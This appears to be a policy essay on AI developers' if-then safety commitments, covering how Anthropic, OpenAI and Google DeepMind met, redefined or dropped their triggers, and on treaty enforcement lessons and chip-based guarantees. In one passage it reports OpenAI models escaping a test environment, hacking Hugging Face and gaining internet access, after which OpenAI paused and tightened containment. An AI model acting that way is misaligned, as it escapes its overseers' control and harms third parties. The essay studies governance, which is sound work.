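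The conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks that would have ended on their own. An optimist might ask for similar protection in an AI agreement, such as proof that the harm had spread to a second country or continued for 12 weeks. Each added condition would make a false alarm less likely but leave less time to respond to real harm. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would ease this conflict. A first incident could bring in inspectors and extra security within days, while a halt to development would require stronger evidence.

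## What AI developers did when their triggers were reached

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each reached or approached triggers in their own policies. They have responded in four ways, and Anthropic has responded in all four. A developer *complies* if it finds that it has reached a trigger and does what it promised. It takes a *precaution* if it cannot tell whether it has reached a trigger but adopts the safeguards anyway. It *redefines* an obligation by changing the trigger or the duty, and *abandons* one by withdrawing the promise.

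### Safeguards against weapons advice

Anthropic's policy used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. The stricter ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on a fixed set of tests and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the threshold.

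When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer show that its model was below the threshold, but it had not shown that the model was above it either. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and Anthropic activated ASL-3. This was a precaution, but the policy required it whenever Anthropic could not show that a model was safe.

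The new safeguards included classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers for weapons content), access controls and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic reports that it could introduce them alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy like this one. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the work deserved so much of their effort.

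On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the duty by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable for weapons advice, but the approaching deadline would also have given Anthropic a reason to find it convincing.

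Anthropic did not fully meet even the narrower duty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed it earlier. A developer can therefore break a manageable obligation unintentionally for eleven months, and outsiders may learn of it only if the developer tells them.

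### Why the threshold persuaded so few people

Anthropic planned to adopt the safeguards itself when it reached a threshold, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it concluded that it had mostly failed to persuade them, because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

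The precautionary wording of the trigger contributed to this problem. In the earlier example, the trigger's firing favoured the pessimist's view by 12 to 1 because the optimist had thought it so unlikely. An optimist would be much less surprised by a trigger that fires whenever a developer cannot prove safety. Suppose the pessimist gives it a 90% chance of firing and the optimist gives it 60%. Its firing then favours the pessimist's view by only 1.5 to 1, and an observer who started at 50% on each view would move to 60% on the pessimist's, instead of 92%. Anthropic's trigger protected the public while the evidence was unclear, but because it could fire without clear evidence of danger, it gave an optimist little reason to reconsider.

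### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if the next level of safeguards was not ready in time. The company's reasons were that the ambiguous evidence had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for more capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve. It cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

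Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause when no model had yet required a pause. It could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it kept the ASL-3 protections and turned the more demanding measures, including protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

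Karnofsky, an originator of if-then commitments, led this rewrite. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. To protect its models from state-backed thieves by then, he wrote, the company would have to pause, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity, so he rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. If he is right, those rivals resemble the optimist who puts the risk at 1%, and they would not be interested in a promise from Anthropic to stop if they did.

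Karnofsky also argues that the policy made it harder to judge models honestly. If Anthropic had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a very damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. The optimist and the pessimist in a contingent contract would face the same difficulty if the party that had to pay also judged whether the trigger had been reached.

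Critics focused on what Anthropic had led people to expect. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. He quotes an earlier online exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the conditions were and had not claimed they would never change.

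Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. His complaint is about accountability for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed the promise. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments would act, and that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could check more of them.

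Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's policy change and became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy, which already contained an escape clause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying the new risk reports. They noted that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release would attract much less attention.

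The record partly supports both the defence and the criticism. The old policy did get Anthropic to build safeguards, but the company also benefited for more than two years from the trust earned by its promise to pause, without ever pausing.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that advances AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 kept only a form of the higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

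That change also ended Anthropic's promise to make a positive case, at the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. This is the clearest example of redefinition in version 3.0, because it removed both an earlier trigger that Anthropic's models were approaching and the obligation attached to it.

METR questioned the company's judgement before the new threshold applied. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate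 frontier projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's own best tests had *saturated*, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

Anthropic said publicly that month that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

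No measurement of research speed is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A second METR study covered the following months. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

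The estimate depended heavily on how METR interpreted the scores. In its main analysis, an index combining many benchmarks was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. The company would then meet a threshold of 2 for its overall pace, but not for its models' contribution. The comparison period could also affect whether the threshold is met, since METR compared the new pace with 2024 and 2025, while the policy uses 2018 to 2024.

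Few outsiders can check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

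On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. By then the threshold covered acceleration that the company observed or expected. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### What the policy required in November 2026

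The announcement did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The table lists the main steps in version 3.0. Version 3.4, in force by November, kept the two situations in which the company must delay.

| Step | Status in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Required whether or not a model reaches the threshold |
| Give the report to an outside reviewer | Required if it covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important information |
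| Get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | Required if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from rivals' models |
| Carry out projects on security, record-keeping and alignment | Public goals, which the company may revise |
| Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Recommended for the industry, and binding on Anthropic if it clearly leads |
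| Delay development or release | Required only if Anthropic clearly leads and cannot make that argument, or if its rivals all can and it has not matched their protection |

Because Anthropic based its announcement on future models, even the outside review might not have been required until a risk report covered a model that had crossed the threshold.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company's response to the growing pace of AI also included the pause in general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported the same day, and the 14-day waiting period. Constantin (2026)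 adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

Amodei called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as first steps towards the legislation he wants. This suggests Anthropic did not think its policy required them. The company took these precautions at its own discretion and can end them the same way.

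How much these delays set developers back is disputed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", whereas Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the pause as a disaster. Nolan also notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so the announcement could also benefit it.

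After the August risk report, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. In November, Anthropic instead declared its threshold met. Karnofsky had expected such honesty to become easier once it no longer led automatically to a pause. The August report gives his view weaker support, because the public statement was more definite than the private one even though little depended on it.

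### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has repeatedly taken precautions without being sure that a model had reached its threshold. Its framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as high in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high in cybersecurity for similar reasons. In both cases it added safeguards and released the system.

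The second decision led to a dispute about what the framework required, even though OpenAI had agreed to treat the trigger as met. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework called for in models rated high in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently over long periods.

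OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 had little to do with these ratings. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the containment, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

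Neither incident was one of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework, so the company was acting as a precaution rather than complying with the framework. It paused quickly and briefly in response to visible failures, and resumed after adding protections. This suggests that incidents can lead a developer to act even when its written triggers do not mention them. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a long delay, since the September pause lasted only 11 days.

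Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) reports that the model reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Later that year, its Deep Think system reached the alert threshold for help with weapons, and the company released it with additional safeguards while continuing to assess the risk. In both cases the company complied with a fairly light duty, because an alert requires it to prepare but not to halt.

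Google DeepMind found that it had not reached a trigger for research automation. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant something weaker than a measurable change in the overall pace, but the two statements would give an outsider different impressions of whether a threshold had been crossed.

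### Cheap obligations and expensive ones

Developers met the obligations that let them continue releasing models. The classifiers, extra testing and safeguards for high ratings required money and effort, but none delayed a release for long. Anthropic withdrew its most expensive obligation, an open-ended pause, before it was triggered. The pauses of 2026 were short, and no written threshold required them.

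The earlier numerical example helps explain why doubt has such different effects. In it, a constraint that costs 10 is worthwhile if *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is above 4%. The threshold is 0.4% for a constraint that costs 1, and 40% for one that costs 100. Suppose tests show only that *p* is between 1% and 20%. That justifies the constraint that costs 1 but not the one that costs 100, and leaves it unclear whether the one that costs 10 is worthwhile. Ambiguous thresholds can therefore support low-cost safeguards indefinitely, but a long pause would need much clearer evidence than any developer has yet produced.

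This sample is small and uneven. The duties developers kept were also the ones they knew how to perform, whereas nobody knew how to meet the highest security standard quickly. A clear test result could also make an expensive duty harder to drop, but no developer has yet faced such a result.

### From company policies to treaties

These cases are weak evidence about how states would behave under a treaty. Anthropic's board can approve changes to its policy without outside consent. A state could withdraw from a treaty or interpret it loosely, but it could not rewrite the text alone. Anthropic's rivals also gave it nothing in return for its promise, so they could not respond by withdrawing a benefit or resuming their own development when Anthropic dropped it.

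Anthropic abandoned the pause mainly because its rivals were not bound. A treaty that covered them would remove that reason, so the February 2026 decision does not show that the company would have refused to pause alongside everyone else. The cases also do not test the bargain between an optimist and a pessimist, because Anthropic's leaders consider the danger substantial and wrote their triggers for themselves. An optimistic government that signed expecting a trigger never to be reached might resist much harder.

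The ambiguity is more likely to carry over to an agreement between rival states. Anthropic had full access to its own models and supported a laboratory trial, but still could not decide whether the models had crossed its biological threshold. Two rival states would have less access to each other's models and more reason to distrust each other's tests. They could agree in advance that doubt counts as a trigger, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, but a state that is optimistic about the risk would then expect the duty to begin much more often and would accept only a less demanding one.

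## Why parties renege after a trigger fires, and what can hold them

An optimist can sign an if-then obligation willingly and still want to escape it once the trigger fires. In the running example, a reward worth 1 is enough to get the unmoved optimist to sign, because it gives the trigger only a 5% chance of firing. If the trigger does fire, this optimist already has the reward and faces the full loss of 7.5 from complying. It finds the trigger uninformative, so it sees no more danger than it did when it signed.

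### Four reasons to renege

A party may renege because the trigger did not persuade it, because it disputes that the trigger has fired, because compliance costs more than it expected, or because it expects the other parties to defect. The table applies the figures from the running example to each case. In the last two rows, the trigger has persuaded an optimist, who now puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and would otherwise gain 40 by complying.

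| Reason for reneging | Assumption | Value of protection | Cost of complying | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party never thought the trigger informative | It still puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% | 2.5 | 10 | −7.5 |
| It disputes that the trigger has fired | It gives the alarm a 10% chance of being real and sees no danger if it is false | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Compliance has become more expensive | The delayed model is very valuable and rivals are close | 50 | 60 | −10 |
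| It expects others to defect | Acting alone cuts the chance only from 20% to 19% | 5 | 10 | −5 |

With the figures in the second row, a sincere optimist would comply if they thought the alarm had more than a 20% chance of being real. A party that keeps contesting the evidence beyond that point probably has another motive. Honest disputes would be more common over a more burdensome constraint, because a sincere party would need clearer evidence to accept it.

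The cost of complying tends to rise for the same reason that the trigger fires. A model that can do what the trigger measures can often do lucrative work too, and rivals may be only months from building their own. A party that based its estimate on an ordinary delay will therefore have underestimated the cost of complying once the trigger fires.

Parties that all take the danger seriously can still break an agreement because they fear that others will defect. Each would comply if it could be sure of the others, so inspections and guarantees may be enough to keep them in compliance. Those measures would not hold a party that still thinks the risk is low after the trigger fires, which needs a penalty or a payment. Outsiders will have trouble telling the fearful party from the unconvinced one, because the unconvinced party can always blame a flawed test or a cheating rival.

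### What a good record of compliance shows

States keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that breaches mostly come from ambiguous texts, limited capacity, or social and economic change. They recommended consultation and assistance over sanctions.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object that states choose which treaties to make. They compare a state to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. A good compliance record may show only that states avoid promises they would want to break. They therefore ask about the *depth of cooperation*, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many treaties with good records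 are shallow. For instance, countries made most of their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol.

Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two states would each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariff high while the other cuts. The only punishment for cheating is to suspend the agreement, and a suspension of two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the suspension has to last longer. Even a threat to end the agreement forever cannot protect a cut larger than 37.19%.

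That result assumes patient states, which value a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain today. For such a state, losing 1 unit in every future period is as bad as losing 19 units now. Suppose an equally patient AI developer sees a 50% chance in each period that its lead will put it beyond punishment. For that developer, the same threat is only as bad as losing about 0.9 units now. A capability powerful enough to set off a trigger may therefore weaken the threat meant to enforce the agreement.

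Suspending an AI agreement would also hurt the party that suspended it. A pessimist that answered a breach by resuming its own dangerous research would raise the risk it had signed to reduce, so the optimist may not believe the threat. Cutting off chips or market access is a more credible threat because it adds no danger.

Downs and colleagues admit some apparent exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test, because nobody can observe what a state would otherwise have done. The theory does fit the record of AI developers, which so far have kept only the promises that were easy to keep.

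### France, Germany and the 3% limit

In the 1990s, largely at Germany's insistence, European Union governments promised to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national output. If a country went over the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could recommend a series of steps. The last was a deposit of up to 0.5% of output, which would turn into a fine if the deficit persisted. A large majority of the countries' finance ministers had to approve each step.

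France and Germany exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003. The figures were not in serious dispute. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to sanctions, but the ministers suspended the procedure instead. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following year but accepted that the ministers could lawfully fail to approve a recommendation. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

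Of the four reasons for reneging, rising cost fits this case best, since both economies were weak and budget cuts would have been painful. Germany broke the rule even though it had believed in it strongly enough to demand it. The ministers judging the euro area's two largest economies also knew that they might want the same leniency one day.

After the debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule on fines, so that from 2011 a fine the Commission recommended would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which allowed fines of up to 0.2% of output. The Commission recommended a fine of zero. The new rule had made it harder for ministers to block a penalty, but the Commission could still decline to propose one.

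### The calibre of battleship guns

The naval powers that met in London in 1936 expected a defection and wrote a response to it into their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Article 4 limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan, which had walked out of the London conference, refused that March. The limit rose, and the United States announced that it would reluctantly build ships with 16-inch guns.

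None of the signatories had to break the treaty. Japan's refusal loosened only the limit on guns, and the 35,000-ton limit on battleships stayed in force. In the British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1937), the navy minister, Duff Cooper, defended written escape clauses by arguing that a state that cannot keep a promise will otherwise find an excuse to break it. A. V. Alexander replied for the opposition that the clauses were so broad that the agreement was "mostly paper". One clause let a government depart from its declared building programme whenever it judged that a change of circumstances affected its security.

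Britain lost out by committing itself to five battleships with 14-inch guns, at £8 million or £9 million each, before Japan had answered. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that nine 16-inch guns would fire a broadside nearly 50% heavier than nine 14-inch guns. He complained that Britain always waited a year or two after others had moved ahead before using its right to respond. An AI developer that adopts a strict limit while its rivals are still deciding risks a similar disadvantage, unless it can reverse its choice quickly.

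The trigger worked smoothly because it depended on a public answer from Japan. It was much harder to find out what Japan was building. Cooper said he had no information about any gun larger than 16 inches, but Downs and colleagues note that Japan's battleship *Yamato* carried 18-inch guns.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and in return the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. If restoring them had required an ordinary vote, Russia or China could have vetoed it. The Council avoided this in Resolution 2231, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to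 continue the relief. Under this "snapback" procedure, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued relief, and opponents could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their letter from earlier that month, E3 (2025), cites more than 60 reports by international inspectors and a stockpile of enriched uranium over 40 times the agreed limit. Mishra (2025), *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that on 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, which needed nine votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

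Russia and China did not accept the result. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), representing China, Iran and Russia, argued that the E3 had no right to give notice because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped part of the dispute procedure. They added that Resolution 2231 had expired, ten years after the deal took effect. The E3 foreign ministers had already said in *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) that their countries had remained committed to the deal and had started the dispute procedure in January 2020.

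The drafters had made the trigger depend on one party's belief, so the Council did not have to argue over the evidence. Opponents instead challenged the E3's right to use the trigger. The United States had met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. An AI treaty would need to specify who may activate a trigger, and whether a party keeps that right after it withdraws or breaks one of its own commitments.

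The sanctions came back automatically, but the monitoring did not. A panel of experts was supposed to report violations, and the Council had to approve its members by consensus. It never did, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The sanctions are still in effect, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but governments that consider them void have little reason to apply them.

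Iran began breaching the nuclear deal in 2019, a year after the United States left it, so the US withdrawal was at least part of the reason. Iran had also stated in 2015 that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so the penalty could end the restraint it was meant to protect. Pessimists in an AI agreement would face the same problem if punishing a violator also released it from inspections.

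### Deciders and defaults

An independent decider helps most when the parties disagree about a narrow fact, such as whether a model passed a test. Handing over a judgement about the danger as a whole is harder. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers letting a council of experts decide when states may relax their limits on AI. A state might weigh mass unemployment against a loss of control over AI differently from the council, or might be less cautious. Finke expects states to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. A decider also wouldn't change the mind of an optimist who accepts the test result but thinks it harmless.

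Under a default of action, the obligation begins unless enough parties vote to stop it. The EU and the Security Council used this design, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses it now. Under the earlier trade rules, either side in a dispute could block a ruling. In the 1990s, WTO members agreed that a ruling would take effect unless all of them rejected it. Downs and colleagues believe the members could not have made such demanding trade commitments without this change.

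States can still defeat a default by keeping the necessary offices empty. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until the body had too few members to hear new cases in December 2019. A state that lost a dispute could then keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could decide. Russia and China did much the same with the Iran panel. An AI agreement could guard against this by keeping inspectors and judges in office until the parties agree on successors, and by fixing their budget in advance.

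A default also makes false alarms harder to stop. The party that has to comply will object if one objection can cancel the obligation, but if cancelling requires everyone's consent, a single pessimist can keep a mistaken constraint in force. Requiring a large majority is a compromise, though a small group of allies may still be able to protect one another.

### Laws, deposits and small steps

The bill Britain debated in 1937 would give the government the powers it needed to carry out the naval treaty. Shipbuilders would have to give the navy full details before they built or converted a warship, and officials could enter shipyards to obtain information. If legislatures pass such laws before a trigger fires, a government cannot later blame its parliament for failing to act. These laws work well against companies, which cannot repeal them. A state can leave its own law unused or repeal it,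 though repeal usually takes time and happens in public, so the other parties would have some warning.

A deposit penalises the breach itself, unlike a bond that covers harm. The unmoved optimist in the table saves 7.5 by reneging, so the deposit would have to exceed 7.5 to prevent that, or 15 if only half of all breaches led to forfeiture. Downs and colleagues argue more generally that a punishment has to match what the violator gains, not what the victim loses.

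A deposit is hard to size because nobody knows in advance how large the temptation to renege will be. If the cost of complying rose from 10 to 60, the unmoved optimist would save 57.5 by reneging, so a deposit of 15 would not stop it. A deposit also works only if someone is willing to take the money. The EU's ministers stopped the procedure against France and Germany before it reached the deposit stage.

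Dividing an obligation into small steps reduces what each side can lose at any one time. Suppose the pessimist pays the unmoved optimist 10 at signing. When the trigger fires, the optimist can keep the 10 and refuse to bear the 7.5 loss. If the pessimist instead pays 1 after each of ten steps, and each step costs the optimist 0.75, the optimist gains 0.25 every time it complies, and the pessimist never risks more than one payment.

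Starting with small steps works only if the danger grows slowly enough for the later steps to arrive in time, and if each step is useful on its own. If the burden rises with each step, a party's early compliance is weak evidence that it will comply later, because it would keep the easy promises anyway. Enforcement therefore needs to grow with the burden.

### Limits built into chips

If an agreement has no technical means of enforcement, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The alternative is hardware that reports or restricts what AI chips do. In one version, each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their AI development by withholding it.

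Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states that distrust each other might build such a system. A *guarantee processor* on each device would produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip had done or would do. Each bloc of countries could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would watch the factories, and a registry would track chips that lacked the mechanism.

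Testers might take apart one device in every thousand to look for tampering. A state that altered 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage, but a state that altered only one would have a 0.1% chance. A large secret training project requires many altered devices, whereas smuggling a powerful model out of the system may require only one. The system is therefore better at enforcing limits on training than at containing a finished model.

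Hardware that only verifies compliance lets everyone see a breach, but someone still has to respond. Hardware that enforces a limit can stop the breach, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Both kinds of hardware have to be in place before the trigger fires, and neither can determine whether a model is dangerous. They help most with parties that would comply if they knew their rivals were complying too.

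### What an optimist would still sign

Stronger enforcement discourages insincere signing, but much more for some optimists than for others. The table compares an agreement that parties can break freely with one they have to keep, assuming each optimist receives a reward of 1 for signing.

| Optimist | Value of signing if it can renege | Value of signing if it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by the trigger | 3 | 3 |
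| Unmoved, thinks the trigger unlikely | 1 | 0.625 |
| Unmoved, thinks the trigger likely | 1 | −6.125 |
| Overall risk of 0.12% | 1 | 0.8 |

The only party that would refuse the enforceable version is an optimist who expects the trigger to fire but would not be persuaded by it. An equally unpersuadable optimist who thinks the trigger is unlikely to fire would sign either version, so its signature is not evidence of sincerity. Enforcement still protects the pessimist if the trigger fires, because that optimist would otherwise renege.

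These figures assume enforcement makes no mistakes. Without the reward, the persuaded optimist gains 2 by signing. That gain would disappear if it saw a 20% chance that a biased decider would impose the constraint when there was no danger, making it lose 10. A deposit also has a cost, even if nobody forfeits it. At 4% interest, keeping 7.5 units in an account that pays nothing costs 0.3 a year, which would use up the gain in less than seven years. A sincere optimist may therefore turn down strict enforcement, and the pessimist should not take the refusal as proof of bad faith.

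Such an optimist would probably accept a decider that answers narrow questions, a default that a large majority can stop, and hardware that verifies what everyone is doing. It has its own reason to want these, because complying is worth 40 to it if its rivals comply but may bring a loss if they do not. It would be more reluctant to let a rival switch off its chips, or to post a deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from a major commercial breakthrough.

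States could find strict enforcement easier to accept if they can lawfully withdraw. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. The remaining parties could use those months to keep a newcomer or the departing state from overtaking them. If construction became faster, they would need a longer notice period or would have to prepare before anyone announced a withdrawal.

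The optimist who expects the trigger to fire and sees no danger in it would stay out of the agreement unless someone paid it more than 7.125. The pessimist would lose little protection after the trigger fired, because this optimist would have reneged on a weaker agreement. But the pessimist would also lose the tests and inspections that the optimist might have tolerated until then.

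## Sunset and review clauses

An optimist who expects the trigger of an if-then obligation to fire, and sees no danger in it, has little reason to accept the obligation. It may still accept a constraint that ends on a known date. A sunset clause ends the constraint on that date unless the parties renew it, while a review clause usually leaves it in force until they agree to change it. Either clause lets parties with different expectations accept the same constraint. The optimist expects nothing alarming to happen before the date, which would be a reason to drop the constraint, while the pessimist expects evidence of danger that would be a reason to keep it.

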